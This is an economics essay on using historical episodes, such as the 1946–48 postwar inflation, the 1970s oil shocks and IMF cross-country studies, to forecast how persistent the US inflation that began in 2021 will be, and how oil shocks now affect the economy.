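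They also disagreed about whether the oil price was a result of easy money. Blanchard pointed out that the low-cost members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, cut production in the mid-1970s while high-cost producers elsewhere increased theirs. Low-cost producers would have no reason to cut back if strong demand were raising the price, but they would if a cartel were restricting supply. Blinder thought causation ran both ways. A strong world economy made it easier for OPEC to keep prices up, but money growth did not cause the Yom Kippur War or the fall of the Shah.

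Barsky and Kilian's stronger argument concerned the GDP deflator. A rise in the price of imported oil should directly raise consumer prices but not the deflator, yet the deflator also rose sharply. Blinder conceded that the supply account did not explain this. Blanchard tried to explain it through wages. Workers whose living costs have gone up ask for more pay, which raises the price of domestic goods. In his example, energy makes up 5 percent of consumption and wages depend equally on current and past prices. A 50 percent rise in the relative price of energy then adds about 5 percentage points to inflation.

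That example also assumes that the central bank supplies enough money to keep output steady, in which case the inflation never ends. If it supplies less, output falls and inflation eventually stops. So even Blanchard's defence of the supply account relies on easy money to explain why inflation lasts. Barsky and Kilian accept that oil caused the spikes in consumer price inflation, but they dispute the cause of the sustained inflation around those spikes. Nelson reports agreement among economists about easy monetary policy, which supports Barsky and Kilian on the sustained inflation.

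In the 1970s, a series of supply shocks probably hit an economy that already had too much demand. This would explain why inflation was rising before the embargo, and why prices other than food and energy were still rising quickly at the end of 1976. Anyone who uses the decade as a guide to a shock that only reduces supply is likely to forecast too much lasting inflation.

The 2000s are a useful comparison because oil prices rose steeply without a return of high, lasting inflation. *Oil Price Shocks, Monetary Policy and Stagflation* attributes that rise to economic change in emerging Asia rather than to the monetary policy of rich countries. It adds that an oil shock need not lead to sustained inflation when the public trusts the central bank to keep prices stable.

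### Choosing a precedent in 2021

Soon after American inflation reached 5 percent in 2021, the White House Council of Economic Advisers looked for precedents. *Historical Parallels to Today's Inflationary Episode*, by Rouse, Zhang and Tedeschi, compared six periods since the Second World War when consumer price inflation had been that high. The table gives each period's dates, its length from the first month to the last, and its explanation.

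| Episode | Length | Origin, according to the council | Key difference from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1946 to October 1948 | 28 months | End of price controls, shortages, pent-up demand | No price controls to remove |
| December 1950 to December 1951 | 13 months | Households buying ahead of wartime shortages, industry shifting to military goods | No hoarding, no broad shift away from consumer goods |
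| March 1969 to January 1971 | 23 months | Long economic boom | No comparable run of growth beforehand |
| April 1973 to October 1982 | 115 months | Two oil shocks | Oil not the main cause |
| April 1989 to May 1991 | 26 months | Oil prices after Iraq invaded Kuwait | Oil not the main cause |
| July to August 2008 | 2 months | Soaring petrol prices | Oil not the main cause |

The council preferred 1946–48. In both periods a national emergency had interrupted the production of durable goods, households had built up savings, and spending surged when the emergency eased. Between 1945 and 1949, a population of about 140 million bought 21.4 million cars and 20 million refrigerators. Postwar inflation fell after two years as supply recovered and demand levelled off, though the economy also went into a mild recession. The council concluded that inflation in 2021 "could quickly decline" once supply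 and demand did the same.

Some of the origins in the table are doubtful. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, 16 months after the fifth episode began, so the invasion cannot have started it. The sixth was an oil shock only in that oil became expensive. *Recent drivers of the real oil price*, which updates Kilian's analysis, attributes most of the run-up in 2008 to strong global demand. The blog Conversable Economist (2021) called the council's explanation of the 1970s a significant oversimplification because it left out the low interest rates before the 1972 election and the imposition and removal of price controls.

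The council set the 1970s aside largely because oil was not driving prices in 2021. That difference would be critical if oil alone had caused the inflation of the 1970s. If easy policy was an essential part of the cause, it mattered more whether policy was too easy in 2021. Conversable Economist noted that the council had not discussed rising federal debt or the Federal Reserve's part in financing it, but also that markets and professional forecasters still expected inflation of about 2 percent in the longer run.

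The council acknowledged that its own choice also had a weakness. It cited an estimate that wartime controls had held the price level 30 percent below where it would otherwise have been. Prices would have had to rise 43 percent to close that gap, so ending the controls could have produced very high inflation without any new shortage or burst of spending. Food prices alone rose 13.8 percent in July 1946, after controls on them expired. In 2021 there were no such controls to lift, so inflation could not rise for this reason.

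By November inflation was higher than most people had expected, and the economist Paul Krugman (2021) defended the comparison in *The right history says don't panic about inflation*. He wrote that the situation was "a lot more like 1947 than like 1979". He recalled that inflation had peaked at almost 20 percent in 1947, stayed high for well over a year and turned into deflation by 1949. He also used the precedent to defend the Biden administration's spending plans, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

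Stevanović (2026) chose the 1970s as his analogue. He argues that by the end of 2020 supply chains were disrupted, oil prices were rising, and monetary and fiscal policy were very loose, as they had been around the first oil shock. He rejects the Korean War episode because it was a short surge in demand from military mobilization, and he considers the 1970s the only candidate that combined lost supply with prolonged inflation.

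This reasoning has two problems. The analogue was supposed to help predict how long inflation would last, so a forecaster in December 2020 could not have used that duration to choose among the candidates. Stevanović also accepts that a rebound in demand helped drive the surge of 2021, which makes demand a poor reason to exclude the Korean War. He replies that demand only makes the 1970s a conservative guide, since they capture the effects of lost supply and may understate the rest. But that holds only if excess demand did not also contribute heavily to the inflation of the 1970s.

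Econbrowser's *Transitory Now vs. 71 Years ago* also uses the Korean War as an analogue. It plots recent inflation over that of exactly 71 years earlier, which lines up 2021 with 1950. A reader objected that American defence spending had risen from 7.3 to 16 percent of GDP in the early months of the Korean War but had fallen from 3.6 to 3.2 percent during the war in Ukraine. This is a fair objection to treating the two wars as the same kind of shock, but households' rush to buy goods in 1950 could still resemble the one in 2021.

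### How the two analogues fared

Both favourites can be compared with actual inflation figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The twelve-month inflation rate reached 5.0 percent in May 2021, peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022 and fell back to 5.0 percent in March 2023. It was 3.0 percent in June 2023, 3.4 percent in December 2023 and 2.9 percent in December 2024.

| | 1946–48 | 1973–82 | From 2021 |
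|---|---|---|---|
| Peak inflation | Almost 20% | 12.2%, then 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Time at 5 percent or more | 28 months | 115 months, with a brief dip in between | 23 months |
| What followed the first peak | A steep fall, then deflation | A partial fall, then a higher peak | A fall to about 3% |

Inflation peaked lower in 2022 than in either analogue, although the first peak of the 1970s was much closer. One possible reason is that both earlier episodes included the end of price controls. Barsky and Kilian note that the controls made inflation look too low in 1973 and that lifting them made it look too high in 1974. With no controls to lift in 2022, a forecaster using either precedent might have expected a lower peak.

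The immediate postwar years were the better guide to how long high inflation would last. That episode lasted 28 months. Counting 28 months from May 2021 gives August 2023 as the last month of high inflation, five months later than the actual one. The longer episode of the 1970s would have put the end in late 2030.

The choice between them also depends on the forecast horizon. For 2021 alone, Stevanović's forecasts based on the 1970s came close to the year's average inflation. Inflation then rose from 5.4 percent in June 2021, when the council's article was in preparation, to 9.1 percent in June 2022. Anyone who had taken "could quickly decline" as a one-year forecast would have concluded that the council had chosen the wrong period. By June 2023, inflation had fallen to 3.0 percent, and the council's choice looked much better.

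The precedent never implied that inflation would fall within a few months. By the council's dates, the postwar inflation lasted 28 months, and Krugman used the episode to argue for patience. The council did not say when current inflation would fall, and its forecast depended on the recovery of supply chains, so critics and supporters could both find support in the same data.

A longer horizon could change the verdict again. The second peak of the 1970s came 83 months after inflation first reached 5 percent, and the equivalent point in the current episode is April 2028. American inflation was back above 4 percent in the May 2026 release, after the new oil shock. A second peak would support the 1970s analogue only if the earlier surge had helped to cause it, for example by making people quicker to expect inflation.

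The good result for 1946–48, an episode of similar length, doesn't prove that the council was right about the mechanism. Another reader of Econbrowser noted that the New York Fed's discount rate, the rate at which it lends to banks, rose only from 1 to 1.5 percent in the late 1940s. Between March 2022 and July 2023, the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero to above 5 percent. The recent inflation may have faded because supply recovered, as the council expected, or because the Fed acted far more forcefully than it had in 1947.

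### What later estimates found and what forecasters could have known

Economists have since tried to divide the surge between supply and demand. Stevanović describes an emerging consensus, which includes work by Blanchard and Ben Bernanke, that supply disruptions started the surge and that demand, supported by fiscal stimulus and easy monetary policy, kept it going. Stevanović reports that 2024 work by Domenico Giannone and Giorgio Primiceri instead found that demand was the main driver, and that the Fed's easy stance added about 3 percentage points to peak inflation. If that refers to the 9.1 percent peak, the Fed's stance accounts for about a third of it.

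Stevanović's own calculation uses the sign test from the start of this section. He fitted a model of US output and consumer prices to data from 1997 to 2019, classifying shocks that moved the two in the same direction as demand and those that moved them in opposite directions as supply. He then removed the demand shocks from the last three quarters of 2021, which lowered peak inflation by about 2.5 percentage points. The supply shocks remained, along with any effect of earlier demand.

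These figures measure different things. The 3 points cover only monetary policy, so they leave out the direct effect of government spending, and the 2.5 points cover only nine months of shocks. Economists also classify the same price rise differently. Blanchard and Bernanke count a jump in commodity prices as a shock to prices, even though they accept that strong demand helped to cause it. In a model like Kilian's, the part of the jump that came from global demand would count as demand.

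Output was also ambiguous evidence of the shock's origin. US output grew strongly in 2021 while prices rose, which points to strong demand. But Krugman noted that output in the autumn was still about 2 percent below what economists would have expected without the pandemic, which suggests that the economy could not produce its usual amount. Consumers had also switched from services to goods. That can overload ports and factories even when total spending is normal, so a shift in demand can look like a shortage of supply.

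Forecasters in 2021 had some of the evidence but none of the later estimates. By July the council could report record-low inventories relative to sales, a shortage of semiconductors, and April vehicle sales more than double those of a year earlier, when much of the economy had been shut. Low inventories fit either origin, since shops run short both when deliveries stop and when customers buy more. The chip shortage suggested lost supply and the sales figures suggested higher demand, so forecasters could reasonably conclude that both were at work, but not how much each contributed.

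The evidence for December 2020 is thinner. Among other signals, Stevanović cites the New York Fed's index of supply-chain pressure, which the bank first published in January 2022. A forecaster at the end of 2020 could have followed shipping costs and delivery times, but not the index that now summarizes them.

Metal prices are a quicker way to check why oil prices have risen. Caldara and colleagues note that metal prices typically respond to world activity even more than oil prices do, and that Bernanke has used commodities such as copper as a sign of global demand because changes in oil supply affect them much less. Lost supply or fear of a shortage is therefore the more likely cause when oil rises alone, while demand is probably part of the cause when metals rise too. Barsky and Kilian reason the same way about scrap metal in 1973.

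In Stevanović's data, American producer prices for metals rose at an average annual rate of 22 percent in 2021. This suggests strong demand, though the pandemic had also disrupted mines and smelters. By November the signs of strong demand were clearer. Krugman wrote that price rises had spread from food, energy, used cars and travel to much of the economy, and that demand seemed to exceed supply. He still preferred 1947 to the 1970s as an analogue, because excess demand had also been part of the postwar surge and had not lasted.

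## Matching the persistence of inflation

The same shock can cause brief inflation in one country and lasting inflation in another. Germany and Italy both faced the jump in oil prices in 1973. German inflation peaked at about 7 percent and soon fell, while Italian inflation reached about 20 percent and stayed high. A forecaster therefore needs an analogue that matches in persistence as well as origin. Persistence is harder to match because it only becomes visible as the episode unfolds.

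### How economists measure persistence

The simplest model of persistence is a first-order autoregression, in which inflation depends on its own value one period earlier:

πₜ = α + ρπₜ₋₁ + εₜ

This is Stevanović's simple equation without its last term, θεₜ₋₁. If ρ lies between 0 and 1 and no new shocks arrive, inflation settles at the long-run mean μ = α/(1 − ρ). Each period, the gap between inflation and that mean shrinks to ρ times its previous size, so after h periods

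πₜ₊ₕ − μ = ρʰ(πₜ − μ)

The half-life is the time it takes for half of the gap to close. Setting ρʰ = 0.5 gives

h = ln(0.5)/ln(ρ)

In three hypothetical economies, inflation has a long-run mean of 2 percent, and a shock has just pushed it to 8 percent. Each period is one quarter.

| ρ | α | Half-life | Inflation after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 quarter | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
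| 0.90 | 0.20 | 6.6 quarters | 5.9% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 34 quarters | 7.5% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

Small errors in ρ matter most when ρ is close to 1. Raising ρ from 0.90 to 0.98 lengthens the half-life from less than two years to more than eight. If ρ equals 1, inflation has no mean to return to.

How persistent inflation appears also depends on the rate used to measure it. Suppose prices jump by 5 percent in one month and otherwise rise at 2 percent a year. The twelve-month rate will stay near 7 percent for a year and then drop back to 2 percent, although the shock lasted only a month. Monthly or quarterly changes avoid this delay.

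### What can look like persistence

Inflation can be high without being persistent in this sense. With α = 5 and ρ = 0.5, inflation has a mean of 10 percent and returns to it quickly after a shock. Waiting will not lower inflation in this case, because 10 percent is the country's normal rate.

Repeated shocks can also keep inflation high. In the economy with ρ = 0.5, a new shock of 3 percentage points every quarter would hold inflation at 8 percent for as long as the shocks continued. On a chart this would look like a single shock that did not fade, but inflation would be almost back to normal a year after the last shock. The American inflation of the 1970s included a surge in food prices, the end of price controls and two oil shocks, so each of these faded faster than the length of the episode suggests.

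The mean may also shift. For example, inflation might vary randomly around 2 percent for ten years and then around 8 percent for another ten, with a standard deviation of 1 point and no persistence. An economist who fits one mean of 5 percent to all twenty years will find that inflation is nearly always on the same side of it as in the previous quarter, and will estimate ρ at close to 0.9. Bleaney (2001), in *Exchange Rate Regimes and Inflation Persistence*, showed that overlooking such shifts biases estimates of persistence upward. Canarella and Miller estimated persistence separately for the periods between shifts and found it lower in most cases.

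### An outcome that nobody knows at the start

Stevanović's case for using the 1970s as an analogue relied partly on how long inflation lasted then. Matching episodes on persistence is a problem for any forecaster, because nobody knows at the start how long the present inflation will last.

The first months of an episode do not reveal its persistence either. With n periods of data, the standard error of an estimate of ρ is roughly

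√((1 − ρ²)/n)

If the true persistence coefficient is 0.9, the standard error of its estimate after four quarters is about 0.22. A range of plus or minus two standard errors runs from 0.46, a half-life of less than one quarter, to above 1, where inflation never comes down. After three years of data, the lower end is still only about 0.65, a half-life of under two quarters. The standard error formula is meant for long records, so the real uncertainty is greater. Before inflation peaks, there is also no decline from which to estimate how fast it fades.

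A forecaster can instead match conditions that exist at the forecast date and plausibly cause persistence, such as how wages respond to prices. The forecaster can also estimate persistence from the years before the shock, but the estimate depends heavily on which years they include.

### How the sample changes the estimate

Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2022), in *What Do Long Data Tell Us About the Inflation Hike Post COVID-19*, tested how much the choice of years matters. They modelled American output, inflation and short-term interest rates together, dividing inflation into permanent and temporary components. Interest rates help to separate the two because a permanent rise in inflation should eventually bring a lasting rise in interest rates.

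Annual inflation rose by 2.77 percentage points between 2019 and 2021. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe estimated the same model twice, on data starting in 1900 and on data starting in 1955, the more usual kind of sample. The changes below are in percentage points.

| | Data from 1900 | Data from 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the permanent component, 2019–21 | 0.51 | 2.38 |
| Share of the total rise | 18% | 86% |
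| Forecast rise in the permanent component, 2019–30 | 0.60 | 2.91 |

The model implies that the surge was mostly permanent when fitted to the postwar years and mostly temporary when fitted to the longer record. The postwar years contain only one other large inflation, which built up over about fifteen years from the mid-1960s and took another six to reverse, so they give the model little basis for treating a large rise as temporary. The longer record includes several short spikes. Inflation rose from 1 percent in 1915 to 17 percent in 1918, around the time of the influenza pandemic, and then fell to −11 percent by 1921. The model attributes only about 2 points of the 1915–18 rise to the permanent component.

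An economist who chooses a sample is therefore also choosing analogues, even without naming any. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe preferred the longer sample because the economic effects of the pandemic were unlike anything since the Second World War, but they acknowledged that they could not settle the matter with either the model or the data.

Later inflation favours the long sample. In *What Do Long Data Tell Us about the Permanent Component of Inflation?*, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2024) added data for 2022 and estimated that the permanent component had risen since 2019 by 1.3 percentage points on the long sample and 5.0 points on the short one. Starting from a trend of 2 percent in 2019, those estimates imply underlying inflation of 3.3 and 7.0 percent, respectively. Actual inflation was 2.9 percent in December 2024.

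Errors in old price data can make inflation look less persistent than it was. If a statistician records prices 3 percent too high in one year and correctly in the next, measured inflation will be about 3 points too high and then about 3 points too low, which adds a reversal that never happened. Kaufmann (2016), in *Is Deflation Costly After All?*, found this effect by reproducing the flaws of nineteenth-century price indexes in modern data.

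In *Missing Persistence*, Gerlach and Stuart studied American inflation from 1784 to 2023 using a statistical method that allows for these errors. The correction more than doubled their estimate of persistence before 1913, and with it persistence appeared almost unchanged over the past 140 years. In *Have we under-estimated inflation persistence before WW1?*, they found that the correction also roughly doubled the estimates for 14 other economies between 1842 and 1913.

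The findings weaken any claim that inflation was naturally short-lived before the First World War. They do less damage to the comparison with 1915–21, because a swing from 17 percent to −11 percent is too large to be mainly a recording error. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe also allowed for larger errors in the data before 1955. This raised their estimate of the permanent part of the 2021 surge from 0.51 to 0.89 points, still far below the 2.38 from the postwar sample.

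### How policy changes persistence

Benati (2008), in *Investigating Inflation Persistence Across Monetary Regimes*, argued that the persistence of inflation depends on monetary policy and is not a fixed property of an economy. If so, an estimate from one period may not apply to another. Benati's evidence comes from countries that moved between regimes, including the gold standard, the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates and inflation targeting, in which the central bank aims for a published inflation rate.

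A 2007 draft by Benati measures persistence by adding up the coefficients on past quarters of inflation, which gives ρ when the model uses only one past quarter. The draft estimates this sum for Britain at 0.44 to 0.56 under Bretton Woods, 0.88 to 0.91 from 1972 to 1992, and slightly below zero after Britain adopted an inflation target in October 1992. Treated as values of ρ, the first two ranges imply a half-life of about one quarter under Bretton Woods and five to seven quarters from 1972 to 1992.

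Inflation also had little or no persistence in Canada, Sweden and New Zealand under inflation targeting. Benati attributes this to people trusting the target, which gives them less reason to predict the next quarter's inflation from the last quarter's. A forecaster who assumed the persistence of the 1970s under such a regime would predict too slow a return to normal and too wide a range of outcomes.

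*The Impact of Monetary Strategies on Inflation Persistence* supports this with data from 68 countries between 1993 and 2013. Explicit inflation targets reduced persistence more than implicit ones, even during and after the financial crisis. Beechey and Österholm (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation Persistence*, treat persistence as a sign of how much weight the central bank gives to stable output, since a bank that is reluctant to let output fall will allow inflation to linger.

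For the United States, even the direction of the change in persistence is uncertain. In Benati's draft, persistence fell after the Volcker disinflation if inflation is measured by consumer prices, but rose if it is measured by the GDP deflator. Allowing for a shift in the mean in the early 1990s lowers estimated persistence substantially. Inflation targeting also coincided with mostly calm years, so estimates from those years may be a poor guide to how inflation behaves after a shock as large as the one in 2021.

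A different comparison is between the countries hit by the 1973 oil shock, which responded to it with different policies. In Italy, wages rose automatically with prices every quarter, public spending grew much faster than tax revenue, and the central bank had to buy government debt that investors did not want. Germany's central bank was more independent and set targets for money growth, and its unions were more willing to accept moderate wage rises. In the United States, inflation fell after 1974 but did not return to its old level before the second oil shock.

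Interest rates alone do not explain these differences. The American policy rate was back at its pre-shock level by late 1974, but Germany also loosened policy at about the same time. A forecaster who bases persistence on "the 1970s" is therefore assuming the American response to the shocks, although the German or Italian experience would give a very different forecast.

### One hundred inflation shocks

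A larger collection of episodes shows how common each outcome has been. Ari, Mulas-Granados and colleagues (2026), in *One Hundred Inflation Shocks*, give the full version of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) study that Ari and Ratnovski summarized in 2023. They began with every case in which a country's annual inflation rose by at least 2 percentage points in a year, and then removed:

- low-income, very small, resource-dependent and centrally planned economies;
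- episodes that overlapped with wars or the COVID-19 pandemic;
- cases where inflation stayed below 3 percent afterward or had averaged more than 25 percent beforehand;
- returns to a recent high rate, except around the oil crises;
- 46 further episodes that looked on a chart like general volatility or the continuation of an earlier shock.

This left 111 shocks in 56 countries between 1973 and 2014. The last step relied on judgement, but 35 of the 46 cases it removed overlapped with other episodes, and restoring them hardly changed the main comparisons.

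Ari and colleagues counted a shock as resolved if inflation returned to within 1 percentage point of its pre-shock rate within five years. The table gives the totals, and the rows for other shocks and for large rises were calculated by subtraction.

| Group | Episodes | Resolved within five years |
|---|---|---|
| All shocks | 111 | 64 (58%) |
| Shocks of the oil-crisis years, 1973–82 | 61 | 29 (48%) |
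| Other shocks | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| First-year rise of less than 10 points | 94 | 60 (64%) |
| First-year rise of 10 points or more | 17 | 4 (24%) |

The resolved cases took 3.2 years on average, which understates the usual wait because it leaves out the 47 unresolved cases. Even if all 47 had ended at five years, the overall average would be 4.0 years.

Inflation returned to its earlier level within a year in only 12 of the 111 cases. Seven of those 12 coincided with the Asian or the global financial crisis, when demand collapsed, so they are poor precedents for a forecaster who expects inflation to fade without a recession.

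In 42 of the 47 unresolved cases, inflation fell at first, then stopped falling or rose again. Ari and colleagues call these "premature celebrations". One possible reason is that energy prices drop back and lower the overall rate while other prices keep rising quickly. Another is that the central bank sees inflation falling and loosens policy too soon.

The evidence on policy is suggestive. Among the oil-crisis cases, countries that resolved inflation raised their real short-term interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) by about 1 percentage point compared with the years before the shock. In countries that did not resolve it, the real rate fell by 4.5 percentage points. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because high inflation lowers the real rate unless the central bank raises interest rates just as much. A central bank could therefore have raised interest rates considerably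 and still have seen its real rate fall.

Growth in the money supply is less exposed to this problem. It slowed by 4 points in the countries that resolved inflation and sped up by 3 points in the others, though the difference was statistically weak. In the unresolved cases, money growth typically fell in the second and third years and then rebounded, which fits early loosening. Ari and colleagues present all these results as associations and do not claim that policy caused the outcomes.

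Whether the 2021 inflation surge in the United States counts as resolved depends on the definition. Average inflation was about 1.8 percent in 2019 and 4.7 percent in 2021. If 2019 is the pre-shock year, inflation had to fall to about 2.8 percent, just below the 2.9 percent of December 2024. The study's rule would use 2020, when inflation was lower, which would lower the threshold. The five-year window closes at the end of 2026, and inflation was 4.25 percent in the May release, after the new oil shock. The episode could therefore count as unresolved even if the original shock had almost faded, because a fixed window does not distinguish persistence from a second shock.

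### When wages and prices rise together

Another IMF study, *Wage-Price Spirals* (Alvarez, Bluedorn and colleagues, 2022), was more reassuring. In a wage-price spiral, workers demand higher pay to keep up with prices, and firms raise prices to cover the cost. The researchers looked for episodes in advanced economies in which both price inflation and wage growth rose in at least three of four consecutive quarters. If a country met this condition several times within three years, they counted only the first. They found 79 episodes, or 100 using manufacturing wages, for which records go back further.

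*Wage–price spirals* (Alvarez, Bluedorn and colleagues, 2024), the later journal version, reported that wages and prices kept accelerating after only about a quarter of these episodes. More often, wage growth and inflation stabilized at higher rates.

The 2022 study also identified 22 episodes that resembled 2021 more closely, with inflation rising, wages growing more slowly than prices, and unemployment flat or falling. On average, inflation then declined while wage growth picked up, so workers recovered some of their lost purchasing power. The IMF published the study in November 2022, and American inflation fell over the following months.

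The exceptions include the best-known analogue, the American inflation of the 1970s. Inflation rose for five more quarters after the third quarter of 1973 and for four more after the second quarter of 1979.

These cases have little influence on the averages because most of the wage records start in the 1980s or 1990s. Only three of the 79 episodes began in the 1970s, two of them in the United States. The manufacturing data cover that decade better and show a similar average pattern, which makes this weakness less serious.

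The two IMF studies seem to disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. If inflation rises from 2 to 6 percent and stays there, Ari and colleagues count the shock as unresolved, while Alvarez and colleagues would count it as a case without a sustained acceleration. The samples also differ, since more than half of Ari and colleagues' 111 inflation shocks date from the oil-crisis years. The wage study by Alvarez and colleagues gives some reassurance that inflation will not spiral upward, but much less that it will return to 2 percent.

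### What a spread of outcomes adds

A single analogue shows one path for inflation but not how unusual that path was. Almost half of the 61 shocks of the oil-crisis years were resolved within five years, but the American inflation of the 1970s, taken alone, makes a failure to return to normal look like the natural result of an oil shock. A forecaster could start from the share of shocks resolved and adjust it for features of the present case.

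Comparing several episodes also helps to test causal claims. In the American episode, expensive oil, easy money and rising wages all accompanied high inflation, so any of them could seem responsible. Adding Germany and Italy shows that oil alone cannot explain why inflation persisted longer in some countries than in others.

The estimate still depends on the choice of reference class. The chance of resolution is 48 percent if the 2021 surge belongs with the oil crises and 70 percent if it belongs with the other shocks.

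### Early signs of persistence

Forecasters don't know at the start how persistent inflation will be, so they look for signs in expectations, wages and the range of prices that are rising. Long-term expectations matter because a firm that trusts the central bank to bring inflation back to 2 percent has less reason to raise its prices quickly. *Monetary policy and (dis)inflation*, from the Dutch central bank (DNB), considers how close expectations are to the target and how much people disagree or feel uncertain about future inflation.

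In the shocks that Ari and colleagues studied, forecasts for inflation three and five years ahead rose more in countries that failed to bring inflation down. But the study averages these forecasts over the year of the shock and the next five years, so the average includes years when forecasters could already see that inflation was not falling. Comparable forecasts begin only in the late 1980s, so this pattern cannot be checked for the oil shocks.

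One sign available at the time of a shock is how stable inflation was in the previous five years. Countries with steadier inflation were more likely to resolve it. This result was strong in the wider sample, which left out the 12 shocks that faded within a year, but weak for the oil crises alone. It disappeared when Ari and colleagues restored the episodes they had removed by visual inspection. In 2021, long-run inflation expectations in the United States were still about 2 percent, which was consistent with the eventual fall in inflation but gave no indication that it would first peak at 9.1 percent.

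Wage growth is an ambiguous sign of persistent inflation. Nominal wage growth slowed in countries that resolved inflation and accelerated in those that did not, but Ari and colleagues had suitable data for only 13 episodes. The IMF's *Wage-Price Spiral Risks Still Contained, Latest Data Suggests* (2023) notes that wage growth can also pick up while inflation is falling, as workers regain lost purchasing power. Treating every rise in wage growth as the start of a spiral would therefore produce many false alarms.

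Average wages can also rise without anyone getting a raise. If one worker earns $10 an hour and another earns $30, the average is $20, but it rises to $30 if the lower-paid worker loses their job. *Comments on "Wage-Price Spirals"* (Levin, 2023) lists such changes in the workforce among the measurement problems, along with changes in weekly hours and differences between people who stay in a job and those who switch. The pandemic made these problems worse by closing some industries and not others.

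A rise in the price of one product may be a change in relative prices, while increases across most of the basket suggest a more general cause. American price rises were broad both at the end of 1976 and in November 2021. Inflation soon climbed again in the first case, but in the second it was down to 3 percent by mid-2023. In both cases, the breadth of the increases showed that the problem went beyond oil, but not how long it would last.

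The size of the initial shock may be more useful, since it is known within a year. Only 4 of the 17 shocks of at least 10 points were resolved within five years, compared with 60 of the 94 smaller ones. The American rise of 2021 was one of the smaller shocks.

A first decline in inflation is much weaker evidence of a lasting decline than it appears. Suppose inflation fell early in all 64 resolved cases, as it did in 42 of the 47 unresolved ones. Then 42 of the 106 episodes with an early fall, or 40 percent, were still unresolved. The share among all 111 episodes was 42 percent, so an early fall hardly changes the forecast. However, the threshold for an early fall was low. Inflation had to drop by only 1 point, or by more than a tenth of the initial rise, within three years. By June 2023, American inflation had reversed most of its increase, which was probably better evidence of a lasting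 decline than the modest falls in many of these cases.

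## Whether the economy and its policies have changed since the analogue

An analogue whose shock has the same origin as the present one can still give a poor forecast if the economy has changed since. Oil prices rose steeply in both the 1970s and the 2000s, but the effects were much milder in the 2000s. Blanchard and Galí (2010), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Oil Price Shocks*, compared how rich economies responded before and after 1984. The Chicago Fed's *The Aftermath of the 2026 Oil Shock* (2026) lists the three changes Blanchard and Galí emphasized: wages had become more flexible, oil took a smaller share of spending, and central banks responded differently to inflation. Blanchard and Galí also attributed part of the difference to luck, since fewer other shocks hit at the same time.

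Each change affects a different stage in the process by which higher oil prices lead to general inflation. Fuel prices rise first, then the prices of goods that firms make or transport using oil. Workers then ask for more pay to cover their living costs. Finally, firms raise prices because they expect everyone else to do so.

### Oil's share of spending

The first stage is mostly arithmetic. If oil makes up a share s of spending and its price rises by g percent, the direct effect on the general price level is about

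s × g

Oil's share of American GDP was roughly 8 percent in 1980 and 3 percent in 2024, according to Kilian, Plante and Richter's Dallas Fed article, *U.S. economy less vulnerable to geopolitical oil price shocks*. A 50 percent rise in the oil price adds 4 percentage points to inflation at the 1980 share and 1.5 points at the 2024 share.

Oil's share of GDP was about the same in 2025 as before the 1973 embargo, according to the Chicago Fed. The Boston Fed's *Reassessing the U.S. Economy's Vulnerability to Oil Shocks* reports that the United States used nearly one barrel of oil for every $1,000 of inflation-adjusted output in the 1970s and now uses less than a third of that. But the price of a barrel, in 2025 dollars, was about $28 before the embargo and $60 before the 2026 shock, by the Chicago Fed's figures. Oil's share of GDP reached 8 percent in 1980, after two huge price rises. The fall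 in that share since 1980 is therefore a good reason to expect less inflation than at the end of the 1970s, but a weak reason to expect less than in 1973.

The indirect routes by which expensive oil raises other prices have changed too. The FRED Blog's *From net oil importer to net oil exporter* lists plastics and electricity among these routes. Electricity now matters very little in the United States, where oil generated about 15 percent of the supply in the early 1970s and 0.7 percent in 2025. Freight still matters because trucks run on diesel, so the price of diesel affects the cost of delivering almost everything. When oil passed $100 a barrel again in September 2026, *Oil is back above $100* (Sataua, 2026) reported that gasoline took up less of household income than it once had but that diesel was at a record price.

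### Importing or exporting oil

When an oil-importing country pays more for oil, the extra money goes abroad. Households have less left for other things, so output and employment fall, which holds down other prices. In an exporting country, the money moves from drivers to oil companies, their workers and their shareholders, many of whom live in the same country.

The United States imported about two fifths of its oil in the 1970s. At oil's 1980 share of spending, those imports would have cost about 3.2 percent of GDP, so a further 50 percent price rise would have sent another 1.6 percent abroad. In 2024 the country had net petroleum exports worth about 0.15 percent of GDP, so the same rise would have brought in less than 0.1 percent. The main benefit of becoming a net exporter is therefore avoiding the earlier loss.

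Kilian and colleagues estimated how much such changes matter, using a model of the United States and the rest of the world. They simulated the loss of 15 percent of global oil supply for one quarter, first with the American economy of 2024 and then with some of its features set back to 1980.

| Economy in the model | Fall in US growth, annualized percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.3 |
| 2024, with oil's 1980 share of spending | 0.7 |
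| 2024, with the 1980 oil trade balance | 1.3 |
| 2024, with both | 5.1 |
| 1980 | 5.6 |

These are annual rates for a single quarter, so the 5.6 points mean that output would have been about 1.4 percent lower. The two changes matter far more together than separately. A country that spends heavily on oil loses more when the price rises, but if it is also a net exporter, it earns more from its sales. A forecaster who checked the differences from 1980 one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

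Känzig, Stock and Zanotti (2026) studied the same change in *From Importer to Exporter*. According to Brookings' *Why oil price spikes no longer guarantee a recession*, their main finding is that the link between oil price spikes and American recessions has weakened, and that consumer spending, share prices and employment all respond more favourably than before. Brookings' *From importer to exporter* describes the damage as softened and "even reversed". Zycher (2026), in *Does a Reduction in the Supply of Oil Make the Economy Stronger?*, objects that oil is still an important input, so having less of it cannot be good for the economy as a whole. That objection is stronger against "reversed" than against "softened". Even in Kilian and colleagues' model, the American economy of 2024 loses a little output.

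An oil shock can raise inflation in exporting and importing countries alike, because world markets set the price of fuel in both. Boston Fed economists estimated how inflation and employment have moved in the 12 months after an oil shock, using monthly data from 1959 to May 2026 and letting the relationship change gradually. A 33 percent shock was associated with about 2.2 percentage points of extra inflation before the mid-1980s, compared with about 1.5 now. The associated loss in employment growth was about 1.8 percentage points in the 1970s and has almost disappeared. These estimates are associations and have wide margins of error.

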